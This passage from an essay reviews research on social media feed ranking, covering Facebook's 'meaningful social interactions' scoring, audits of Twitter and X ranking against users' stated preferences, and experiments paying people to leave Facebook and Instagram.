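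Later studies have left the distinction in doubt. Burke's early work used four categories: communication received, communication sent to a particular person, broadcasts to everyone, and passive consumption. According to *Observed Instagram use and satisfaction with life*, later researchers dropped the first category and merged the second and third into "active use", which lost the difference between talking to a friend and posting to the world. The early findings looked fairly uniform, but *Don’t put all social network sites in one basket* points out that most came from Facebook alone.

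Later findings conflicted. *Social Media Use and Well-being With Bipolar Disorder During the COVID-19 Pandemic* mentions a study that linked active use to more meaning in life, and a replication that found the opposite. *Bidirectional Associations of Adolescents’ Momentary Social Media Use and Negative Emotions* describes the evidence from one-time surveys as mixed and the evidence from studies that follow people over time as sparse. One such follow-up study found that more browsing predicted worse depressive symptoms six months later, which supports Facebook's view. It also found that depressive symptoms predicted more posting, so active use may partly be a response to distress. *Effects of Social Media Use on Youth and Adolescent Mental Health* covers a study in which girls who used Facebook passively and boys who used it actively were more likely to suffer. If that is right, a single rule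 about active and passive use will suit only some users.

The distinction still has support. *Does imitating the “hand-gesture dance” on social media reduce anxiety?* summarizes a meta-analysis of 78 studies, which found that communication and active use were correlated with several signs of well-being, though people who are doing well may just talk to their friends more. *Scrolling, Chatting, and Posting* separates messaging friends from posting content because messaging is often more social, which restores part of Burke's original scheme. On balance, the research gives some reason to encourage conversation between friends, but little reason to treat every comment as beneficial.

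### How Facebook counted meaningful interactions

Zuckerberg announced the redesign on 11 January 2018. Nieman Lab (2018) reported that the feed would favour posts from friends, family and groups over public posts from businesses, brands and the media. Facebook acknowledged that people would see less from publishers because space in the feed is limited. According to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018), the reduction covered only unpaid posts, so it did not apply to advertisements.

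Facebook named its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (CNN, 2021) and Hagey and Horwitz's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Wall Street Journal, 2021) describe it using the leaked documents. Metz gives the following points for the first half of 2018.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
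| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

An interaction was significant if it contained about five or more different words, and a share or message also qualified if it contained a photo or video. Hagey and Horwitz list an RSVP at 30 points, but the two accounts otherwise agree. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number that depended on the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

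A full-sentence comment is worth 30 times as much as a like. Comments from strangers are multiplied by 0.3, so each one, even an insult, still counts for as much as nine likes from friends. Suppose a baby photo gets 20 likes and two one-sentence comments from friends, whose interactions count in full. It earns 20 + (2 × 30) = 80 points. A news story that gets no likes but 12 full-sentence comments from strangers arguing with each other earns 12 × 30 × 0.3 = 108 points.

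Employees had little more than a month to choose these numbers. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful, and learned that people cared more about who was interacting than about the type of interaction. They also studied experiments that had given some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. The scale therefore combined what people found meaningful with what kept them posting, and the two could conflict. Many users placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's friends. A reshare with a sentence attached still earned 30 points. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research nonprofit, observed that the document didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

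In the transcript of the *META Q4 2017 Earnings Call*, Zuckerberg tells investors that Facebook will count the interactions, on and off the platform, that people themselves report as meaningful. The leaked scale instead counted actions and used people's reports to help set the weights.

Facebook used MSI to measure the feed's success and favoured posts that were likely to raise it. One component, "downstream MSI", raised a post's ranking if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. A post could therefore appear high in someone's feed because of how other people were likely to react. To that extent, Facebook was using each person's feed to produce interactions elsewhere, and it is hard to call that tailoring the feed to that person.

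### The 50 million hours

On 31 January 2018, in its fourth-quarter 2017 results, Facebook (2018) announced that its changes had reduced time on the site by roughly 50 million hours a day. This was about 5 percent of all time on the site, or around two minutes a day for each of its 1.4 billion daily users. Facebook attributed the reduction to changes that included showing fewer viral videos. The new priority for friends and family could not have caused it, because the reduction took place in the last three months of 2017, before Zuckerberg announced the redesign. Huddleston (2018) nevertheless attributed it to that priority in *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes*, and others have often repeated the mistake.

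On a favourable reading, Facebook gave up some of its users' attention for their own good, even though it depended on advertising. As evidence for this, Zuckerberg said in advance that he expected time on the site to fall. Investors also saw daily users in the United States and Canada fall by 700,000 from the previous quarter, the first such fall in Facebook's history, which the chief financial officer attributed partly to changes meant to improve quality.

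But the lost time had earned Facebook relatively little money. The same executive told investors that passive video brought in less per hour than other uses of the site. Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, added that people who interact with friends look at more posts, which leaves more room for advertisements. Time on the site may also have been falling already. Nieman Lab's *Is Facebook celebrating time better spent, or time spent elsewhere?* (2018) noted that two measurement firms, Nielsen and Comscore, had found that Americans were spending fewer minutes on the site, and quoted an analyst who suspected that Facebook had announced its changes in response.

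The leaked documents support part of that suspicion. Likes, comments and reshares had declined through 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Employees feared that users might eventually leave, and the redesign was meant to reverse the decline. In an internal training video, an employee gave two reasons for the change: Facebook had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

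The redesign also helped the business. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Facebook had predicted, but that the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. According to an internal note from November 2019, which Metz cites, MSI increased daily users, revenue and even the time people spent viewing their feeds during 2018. Both accounts may be right, since people also spend time on Facebook outside the feed. Facebook accepted a loss of viewing time in late 2017, probably in part for the sake of well-being, but it is harder to find a case where well-being conflicted with the business and Facebook chose well-being.

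### Why counting comments rewarded arguments

Facebook wanted people to feel closer to each other. It couldn't observe closeness, so it counted comments, which friends exchange. But people also comment when they are angry, and an argument can go on far longer than congratulations on a new baby. Comments may be a fair sign of closeness across a whole feed but a bad one among the posts with the most comments, which a ranking by comments puts at the top.

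Alpert (2018), a Facebook engineer who hadn't worked on the redesign, imagined how a company might choose its measures. It starts with likes, comments and time spent because they are "directionally accurate", then learns that much of the time isn't well spent and looks for something better. But a measure that is directionally accurate when a company adopts it can stop being so once publishers, politicians and others who post for work learn what the feed rewards and start aiming for it.

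In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that "MSI ranking isn't actually rewarding content that drives meaningful social interactions". One of BuzzFeed's lists, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Its posts about self-care and animals had trouble getting noticed, and Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. He had an interest in the matter, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13 percent in the first half of the year. Facebook's researchers checked his complaint, and a memo that November reported that links to BuzzFeed with more negative comments also got more clicks. The same was true of 13 other popular publishers and websites.

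Political parties told Facebook much the same. In an internal report from April 2019, researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated the new ranking had shifted its posts from 50 percent negative to 80 percent. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

Public data from the same period look similar. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) summarized a report by NewsWhip, a company that tracks social media. Articles on abortion, religion and guns had risen, and "angry" was the top reaction to political content. Engagement was 50 percent higher in early 2019 than in 2018, but only about 10 percent higher than in 2017. Engagement in 2018 must therefore have been roughly a quarter lower than the year before, and most of the 2019 increase was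 a recovery from that drop.

### What the redesign caused

Politics, rather than Facebook, could explain some of this. Nieman Lab acknowledged that the divisive articles might have risen anyway. In Spain, insults and threats on public Facebook pages about politics and society rose by 43 percent in the 15 months after the 2017 clashes over Catalan separatism, but the constitutional crisis alone could have caused this. Parties that run negative campaigns also have a motive to blame the algorithm. Their statements are still evidence, because they were admitting to conduct they could have kept quiet about, and parties in several countries gave the same explanation.

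Facebook had already begun counting each reaction emoji as five likes in 2017, the year before the redesign, according to *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article based on the same documents. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the article made this sound like a decision to promote anger. Facebook had raised the value of all five new emoji, including "love" and "haha", and had not intended to help angry posts.

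The best causal evidence comes from Facebook's own attempts to undo parts of the system. In early tests, lowering the weight of downstream MSI for posts about civic matters and health reduced the spread of false content. When the company later stopped counting angry reactions, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. These results show that particular weights were making the feed worse in specific ways, but the documents contain no experiment that could show whether the redesign made whole countries angrier or more divided.

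Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and pointed to research showing that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. Another representative told Metz that MSI wasn't a "sea change", because the ranking had already used likes, comments and shares, and that Facebook had run three tests of the scale before launching it. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimization to some extent and that the company has a team to limit the damage. But Peretti's main complaint was about how publishers adapt, and tests on a sample of users can't show that.

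The documents also record that posts from close connections were more trustworthy and that users found them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys during the summer of 2018, many users said that the quality of their feeds had fallen. In slides from May 2018 titled "Is Ranking Good?", which Gizmodo published, an employee reported that ranking increased the time people spent on Facebook but fostered worse friendships. That finding concerned ranking in general, so it doesn't show whether MSI helped or hurt, but it suggests that more activity and better friendships were separate goals.

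### Repairing the weights

In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook make exchanges between users less harmful by extending its changes to downstream MSI beyond civic and health posts. According to her notes, he was open to a test, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had introduced MSI two years earlier as a sign that people were having worthwhile exchanges.

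The angry reaction took even longer to fix. In 2018, Facebook cut the weight of every emoji reaction from five likes to four. In 2019, its data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and toxic posts, and employees proposed giving different emotions different weights. Managers decided against it out of what one employee called caution about distinguishing between emotions. In 2020, the company cut every emoji to one and a half likes, and in September it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Users were as active as before, so at least in this case, the supposed conflict between quality and engagement that had delayed the change didn't exist.

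Demotions had a different fault. Facebook could halve the score of a post that its software judged harmful, which was enough to bury a post with a typical score of a few hundred. But scores had no upper limit, and in 2019 a data scientist discovered that a few posts scored as high as a billion, so they would stay at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved.

The same reaction could also mean different things in different places. In Myanmar, people took a "haha" on a serious post as an insult, but it earned the same points there as anywhere else. Employees kept trying to refine the MSI score. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, indexes documents describing a test of changes to MSI against a survey about individual comments and a plan to filter out bullying and bait for comments.

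Facebook eventually gave up on the approach for politics. It had reduced downstream MSI for civic and health posts in the spring of 2020. In August 2021 it said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Cunningham and colleagues describe the resulting policy more strongly, saying that Facebook stopped using these predictions to rank political posts higher. Backstrom explained that for sensitive subjects the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. The decision came after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol and surveys in which users asked for less politics, so concern about MSI was only one reason for it.

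### From friends back to video

The rest of the "time well spent" programme mostly gave users tools rather than changing the ranking score. In August 2018 Facebook and Instagram added a daily count of minutes spent in the app and an optional reminder at a limit the user chooses. Voices of VR's *Ethical Design of Humane Technology with Tristan Harris* credits Harris's movement with getting features for more mindful use into iPhones and Android phones as well. In *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being*, Docherty and Biega (2022) criticize this approach for making well-being a matter of self-control, which relieves platforms of responsibility. They also argue that well-being depends heavily on income, housing and other conditions that no measure of app use captures. A time limit can still help someone who wants one, but it doesn't change how the feed chooses posts.

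Instagram began testing hidden like counts in 2019 to ease the pressure of comparing one's posts with other people's, and in 2021 it let all users hide them. As with other user controls, few people used this option, and hiding the counts doesn't remove likes from the ranking.

Facebook's commitment to interaction between friends began to weaken within months of the redesign. In April 2018 the company found that relying on MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used its Android app each day. By the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it would combine MSI with more video. In early 2019 the ranking team decided that pursuing MSI no longer increased visits and that ranking public content was a better strategy. Facebook adapted its measure to local conditions based on whether people kept opening the app.

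In an April 2022 email published in Internal Tech Emails' *Facebook's "cultural relevance is decreasing quickly"* (2025), Zuckerberg wrote to colleagues about moving resources from other parts of Facebook into Reels. He agreed with the moves but also wanted a distinct vision for the Facebook app. Short videos are close to what he had described in 2018 as passive consumption. Meta's survey-based ranking of Reels now aims to match videos to each viewer's interests, although Zuckerberg had earlier told his product managers to give up the goal of helping people find relevant content.

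## Twitter: what people engage with and what they say they want

Most of what outsiders know about Facebook's ranking comes from leaks, but in February 2023 researchers studied Twitter's ranking without the company's help. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected posts from people's personalized and chronological feeds and asked each person which posts they wanted to see. They could then compare what the algorithm showed each person with what that person said they wanted.

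Earlier studies had found that emotional posts get more engagement, but most couldn't tell whether the ranking promoted these posts or people simply followed emotional accounts. Comparing the ranked feed with the chronological feed helps separate these explanations, because the chronological feed depends on whom the user has chosen to follow. But a user might want the angriest posts from those accounts and have no setting to request them. To check this, the researchers had to ask users about individual posts.

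### How the audit worked

The 806 participants were American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension copied the first ten posts from each person's personalized feed while hiding the page from view. The researchers also fetched the ten newest posts from the chronological feed. They showed each person both sets in random order, leaving out advertisements, and asked the same questions about every post: what the author seemed to feel, how the post made the reader feel, and whether it was political. For political posts, they also asked which way the post leaned, whether it attacked the other side, and how it changed the reader's opinion of the left and the right. The last question asked whether the reader wanted to be shown tweets like this one when using Twitter, with the answers "yes", "indifferent" and "no".

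An earlier version of the paper, released under the same title (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), gives the averages behind the published effects. In the table, emotions are rated from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"), and the wish to see similar posts is rated from −1 ("no") to 1 ("yes").

| Outcome | Chronological feed | Personalized feed | Effect in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
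| Posts attacking the other political side | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | 0.94 | 1.03 | +0.12 |
| Wish to see similar posts, all posts | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 |
| Wish to see similar posts, political posts only | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

Authors' anger rose by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), almost half the usual spread between people's chronological feeds. In absolute terms the rise is small, equivalent to about two posts in ten going from "not at all" angry to "slightly" angry. Attacks on the other political side rose by about three posts in a hundred.

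The two feeds contained similar numbers of political posts, but the algorithm chose different ones. Among political posts, authors' anger was 0.75 SD higher in the personalized feed. Posts in that feed also left readers feeling worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 SD, and slightly better about their own side.

The posts picked by the personalized feed's algorithm made readers happier, but also angrier and slightly more anxious and sad, so every emotion that Milli and colleagues measured increased. The researchers had predicted that the feed would make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious. Platforms test how well their rankings retain users, and the researchers assumed that people would return to a feed that made them feel good.

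### A mixed verdict on the algorithm

Compared with the chronological feed, users liked the algorithm's posts slightly more overall but its political posts less. The overall gain is about the same as one post in 43 changing from "indifferent" to "yes". The loss on political posts is larger, equivalent to one in 15 changing from "yes" to "indifferent". These results don't show that the algorithm gave people feeds they disliked or, at least in politics, that it was better than the chronological feed at finding what they wanted.

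The overall gain also looks modest for a system that predicts each person's reactions, because the chronological feed, which favours whoever posts most often, is easy to beat. News outlets such as Reuters and the New York Times appeared often in participants' chronological feeds and much less in their personalized ones. The typical post was an hour and a half old in the chronological feed and 15 hours old in the personalized one, so the algorithm had many more posts to choose from. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm, but they evidently didn't like the posts much more.

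Posts by Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared 151 times in participants' chronological feeds and 1,387 times in their personalized ones, by far the largest increase for any account. During the study, the news site Platformer reported that Twitter had added code to boost his posts, which Musk denied. If the report was right, part of the difference between the feeds came from Musk's wishes rather than from predicted engagement.

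Participants in the audit reacted to posts while answering about half an hour of questions, whereas people normally scroll past many posts without a thought. Some may have tired of the survey, although the researchers excluded anyone who failed their attention checks. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users. Democrats made up 56 percent of participants, compared with 43 percent of the Twitter users in a large 2020 election survey. The effects on feelings towards political opponents may fade, since experiments that changed people's feeds for months found no lasting effect on polarization.

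Other limits could make the measured effects too small. People who post learn what the algorithm rewards, and users follow accounts that it shows them, so the algorithm has already partly shaped the chronological feed. The two feeds also shared, on average, more than two of their ten posts.

### Why more engagement can mean more value or less

People sometimes act against their own considered wishes, so a system trained on someone's behaviour can choose posts that the person doesn't want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model this as a conflict between an impulsive and a reflective self in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. Their example is a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, while the guest is hoping someone will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine.

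YouTube's case needed only the numbers of wanted and unwanted items in this model. To see when a longer session leaves someone better off, each item also needs a value. Let v be the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested, and W the value of whatever else the person could be doing. As before, q is the chance that the reflective self stays interested after each item, and p is the chance that the impulsive self keeps scrolling once the items have stopped being worth anything. A visit lasts for an average of 1/(1 − q) wanted items and p/(1 − p) unwanted ones, and its expected net value is:

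net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Take W = 1 and v = 2, so each wanted item brings a net gain of 1 and each unwanted item a loss of 1. Suppose q starts at 0.9 and p at 0.8, and the platform then tries two changes to its videos. One makes them more tempting, raising p to 0.9. The other makes them hold the reflective self's interest longer, raising q to 14/15.

| | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net value |
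|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| More tempting videos | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| Videos of more lasting interest | 15 | 4 | 19 | 11 |

Both changes lengthen the session from 14 items to 19. One nearly wipes out the benefit to the person and the other nearly doubles it, but a platform that records only session length can't tell them apart. This would be true even if the company cared only about its users' welfare, which the model assumes in order to separate the error of treating behaviour as preference from the pursuit of advertising money. A charity's browser plug-in would have the same flaw if it ranked posts by engagement.

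If the platform keeps making its videos more tempting, the session grows to 20 items when p reaches 10/11, and the person gains 10 from the wanted items and loses 10 on the unwanted ones. Any further increase in temptation makes the visit a net loss, so the reflective self decides not to open the app. The company sees engagement climb and then drop to zero, as when a heavy user suddenly deletes an account. The paper proves that when only temptation changes, the feed with the longest sessions always leaves the user with no net benefit.

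Temptation isn't always bad, however. Suppose that more tempting videos are also somewhat more enjoyable, so that v is 2 + 0.4p. With q still at 0.9, the net value rises from 10 when p is 0 to 11 when p is 0.5, then falls to zero when p is about 0.93. The person would be best off with sessions of 11 items, while a platform maximizing session length would settle on about 24. Engagement is therefore a good guide to this person's benefit only up to 11 items.

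In the model, retention is also limited evidence of a feed's value. People who keep coming back do benefit, because the reflective self decides whether to visit. But someone who gains 1 from each visit returns just as reliably as someone who gains 11, so retention can be evidence that a feed is better than nothing but provides little evidence of how much better.

The model simplifies a great deal by assuming that people correctly estimate what a visit will be worth to them and that the feed doesn't respond to what they do during the visit. It also treats the reflective self's wishes as the person's true preferences, whether or not they are wise. The Twitter audit loosely fits the model, since Twitter's ranking kept people on the platform longer, yet they wanted its political posts somewhat less than those in the chronological feed. But the audit measured people's opinions of posts, not temptation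 or the value of a visit.

### A feed ranked by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. From the roughly twenty posts each person had rated, they took the ten that scored highest on the question about wanting similar posts, breaking ties at random. Posts in this feed expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than those chosen by Twitter's algorithm, and readers' own emotions differed in the same way. The feed was also less partisan and had fewer attacks by one political side on the other.

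The political improvement came almost entirely from removing posts by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common. A Democrat, for example, would see fewer Republicans insulting Democrats but about as many Democrats insulting Republicans. The simulated feed and Twitter's algorithm didn't differ significantly in how they affected readers' feelings about the two sides.

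Such a feed might not be better for the reader. People would be less angry and would get more of what they asked for, which counts in its favour on both hedonism and desire theories. But if understanding one's fellow citizens is good for a person whether or not they want it, losing the opponents' posts could leave the reader worse off. How much worse off would depend on the posts, since people learn little from insults.

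The answers also reflect only the wishes of the person answering. When someone says they want to see a post mocking the other party, the people it mocks have no say. A ranking could satisfy every user's stated preferences and still spread contempt between them. Personalizing each feed more accurately would not fix this, because the harm falls on people other than the feed's user.

Milli and colleagues tried a variant that broke ties in favour of posts without political attacks. It showed far fewer attacks without increasing the share of posts from the reader's own side. Since the change affected only ties, users got just as much of what they said they wanted. The researchers chose to favour civility, though, and a company that adopted the rule would be making that choice for all its users.

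The simulation had only about twenty posts per person to work with, and Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen half of them. People might welcome polite posts from their opponents if the pool included any. People also don't always favour their own group on reflection. On Facebook, Amanda Agan and colleagues found that ranking by stated preference reduced how much people saw from their own race or religion, while ranking by engagement increased it. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own party partly on reflection, and other groups they belong to more by reflex.

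### Asking about ideals

Results also depend on what researchers ask. The audit asked people whether they wanted to see similar posts. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* describes an experiment that compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual preferences and enjoyed them more. But with recommendations based on their ideal preferences, they felt their time was better spent, were willing to pay more, and were more inclined to use the service again.

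These judgments conflict, though the same people made them. People enjoyed one set of recommendations more but felt their time was better spent with the other, so a company that consults its users must still decide which answers to follow. Users' stated intention to return suggests that following their ideals needn't hurt retention, but it would take a longer trial to show that they really came back.

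*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight Facebook posts and react naturally. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts based on how much they wanted such content in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources, but didn't engage more with those sources than with others. One participant said that liking a single conspiracy theory post on social media had once led to many similar ones.

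In interviews, 20 participants then built a news feed from 15 posts for an invented person: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with the same 15 posts ranked by the engagement they had received on Facebook. The participants' feeds put more trustworthy sources at the top and resembled the engagement ranking even less than random selections did. They were also about as politically mixed as the engagement ranking, whereas selecting posts by people's answers in the Twitter audit had removed their opponents' posts.

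Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that ranking by stated preference needn't create echo chambers, but the participants were choosing for somebody else. A person may think a young conservative ought to read a range of views and still not want those posts in their own feed. The researchers also made sure the 15 posts covered both sides, and 30 percent of the participants were political independents. The researchers excluded four people whose stated and revealed preferences didn't conflict by the study's measure, so the interviews can show how people think about the conflict but not how common it is.

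### The values that X's algorithm promotes

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares the feed of X, as Twitter was by then called, with what people said they valued in life. In the autumn of 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, and gave them a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and the preservation of nature, from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A language model then labelled the values that posts in their feeds expressed.

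The researchers measured which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the personalized "For You" feed. They compared the result with each person's own ranking of the values, using a correlation that is 1 if two rankings match and −1 if one reverses the other. People tended to follow accounts that shared their values, with a correlation of 0.30 between their own values and those in the accounts' posts. The correlation between people's values and those the algorithm promoted was −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats, and −0.04 for Republicans. A replication found correlations of −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

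The algorithm gave the largest boost to posts expressing values such as tradition, security and obeying rules, and it demoted posts about caring and concern for others. The analysis appears to estimate these boosts for users in aggregate, not for each person. If so, the negative correlation needn't mean that the algorithm had learned to go against each person's values. The same general boost would match some people's values and conflict with others', and it could produce much of the difference between the parties.

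Epstein and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on replies. Participants' likes and reposts usually fitted their values. Their replies fitted less well, and Democrats' replies had a slight negative correlation with their values (−0.07). X gave predicted replies much more weight than predicted likes. If a Democrat replies angrily to conservative posts, the algorithm may count the replies as interest and show more of those posts, which leads to more replies. Facebook's ranking, which gave points for comments, had the same weakness.

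The data on replies are thin, however. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 participants, and replies made up 6.8 percent of engagement, which would be about 65. They say others still need to test the explanation experimentally. Stanford HAI reported that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the paper's figures for likes and reposts suggest the opposite.

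Better support for the explanation came from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. In an August 2026 post quoted in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, he said the study's finding was no longer true. According to Bier, predicting replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", and X knew that angry replies led people to see more of it. The month before, X had multiplied the weight of predicted replies by 15 for posts by friends, and Bier said ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. He didn't publish data, and X hadn't formally responded to the study.

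Ranking by people's values is technically possible. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes controls that let users set the weight of each of Schwartz's values. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, the resulting feeds matched users' values and differed substantially from feeds ranked by engagement. But Epstein told Stanford HAI that such a feed might do little more than echo a person's tastes. His colleague Michael Bernstein wants feeds to strike a balance and help mend disagreements, which would again require designers to pursue a goal that users may not request.

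### What hiding hostile posts costs a platform

A platform might lose money by removing hostile posts, even if users and designers agreed that its feed should contain less hostility. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which a browser extension hid toxic posts from a random group of people on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. These people spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements than the comparison group. Their own posts also became less toxic, which may have benefited other users.

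How much engagement a platform loses by changing its feed may depend on how it makes the change and which kind of engagement it counts. Milli and colleagues cite a Twitter experiment by Piccardi and colleagues that moved posts hostile to political opponents further down the feed instead of hiding them, and people liked and shared posts as much as before. But steady likes won't make up for shorter visits if a company earns its money from time spent and ad views. Shorter visits don't show that people were worse off. In the worked example, for instance, going back from the more tempting videos to the original feed would cut the session from 19 items to 14 and raise its value to the person from 1 to 6.

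## What happened to people paid to leave Facebook and Instagram

Several research groups have tested whether people are better off without a platform by paying randomly chosen users to leave one and comparing their mood with that of users who stayed. Leaving removes friends' posts, groups and advertisements as well as the ranking, so these experiments measure the effect of the whole platform and give only indirect evidence about the effect of the ranking.

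### The 2020 election experiment

The largest experiment, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), took place before the 2020 US presidential election. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all American adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform they were studied on. Meta put invitations at the top of people's feeds, and only those willing to deactivate their accounts for $25 a week could take part. The researchers paid a randomly chosen 27 percent of participants $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election. They paid the rest, the control group, $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks.

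In all such studies, participants know whether they have left, and someone who expects a break to be refreshing may report feeling refreshed. The control group's week off was meant to reduce this problem by ensuring that everyone had at least joined a study about leaving. But the people who left for longer still knew it, and the researchers say they can't rule out some influence on the answers.

Before and after the experiment, participants rated how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious, on a five-step scale from "never" to "all of the time". The researchers combined the answers into one index. Compared with the control group, people who left Facebook improved by 0.060 standard deviations and people who left Instagram by 0.041. On both platforms, happiness changed most and anxiety least.

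These figures describe the effect of staying off completely, which not everyone did. On a typical day, 15 to 20 percent of the people paid to stay away for six weeks used the platform anyway, compared with about 90 percent of the control group. For Facebook, being in the six-week group cut the share of days with any real use by about 87 percent. The researchers in effect divided the raw difference in mood, about 0.052 SD, by that fraction (0.052 / 0.871 = 0.060 SD).

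The Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the Instagram result is less secure. The study had 61 main outcomes, most of them political, and with so many tests a few will look significant by luck. After adjusting for this, the Instagram effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) give the same estimates in the journal version, published that November under the same title. Several authors worked at Meta, but the academics were unpaid and had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication.

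### How much difference leaving made

An improvement of 0.060 SD, the figure for Facebook, would move a person with the median mood from the 50th percentile to the 52.4th. The improvement for Instagram would move that person to the 51.6th. Averaged over both platforms and all three emotions, the change is equivalent to 3.8 percent of people going from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often".

Allcott and colleagues compare this with psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness, which improved well-being by an average of 0.27 SD in a review of 419 trials. Leaving Facebook therefore had about 22 percent of the effect of an average treatment, and leaving Instagram about 15 percent (the 2025 version prints these two figures in reverse order). Differences between some groups in the sample were much larger. Republicans scored 0.48 SD higher than otherwise similar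 Democrats, and women scored 0.22 SD lower than men.

The Facebook effect appeared mainly among people aged 35 and over. The Instagram effect was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 SD, and less than half as large in every other group. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, and anyone who divides a sample in enough ways will find some group that stands out. A test of whether the four age and sex groups on Instagram differed at all fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.062). The result for young women is weak evidence by itself, but a good reason to run another experiment. It can't settle the dispute over teenagers, because these women were adults.

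Fewer than one percent of the people invited completed the study. The researchers weighted the sample to match each platform's users on race, party, education and several measures of use. Weighting can't correct for the absence of people who wouldn't give up their accounts for $25 a week, and they may be the ones who would have lost most by leaving.

The timing could also have affected the results, since elections are stressful and people see political news on social media. The control group's mood fell by 0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations around the election, and leaving either platform offset more than half of that drop. But only about 6 percent of what people saw on Facebook in 2020 was political. The benefits of leaving looked somewhat larger for politically active people, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore provides no clear evidence that the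 election caused the effect, though only a trial at a politically quieter time could rule that out.

### Where the time went

About a quarter of participants let the researchers track the apps on their phones. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on its app, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. People who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on its app and used all of that time on other apps. In both groups, the replacements included TikTok, YouTube, Twitter and Snapchat, so some of the time went to other feeds ranked by engagement. The experiment compares Facebook or Instagram with whatever people used instead, and can't show how they would feel if they gave up all such feeds.

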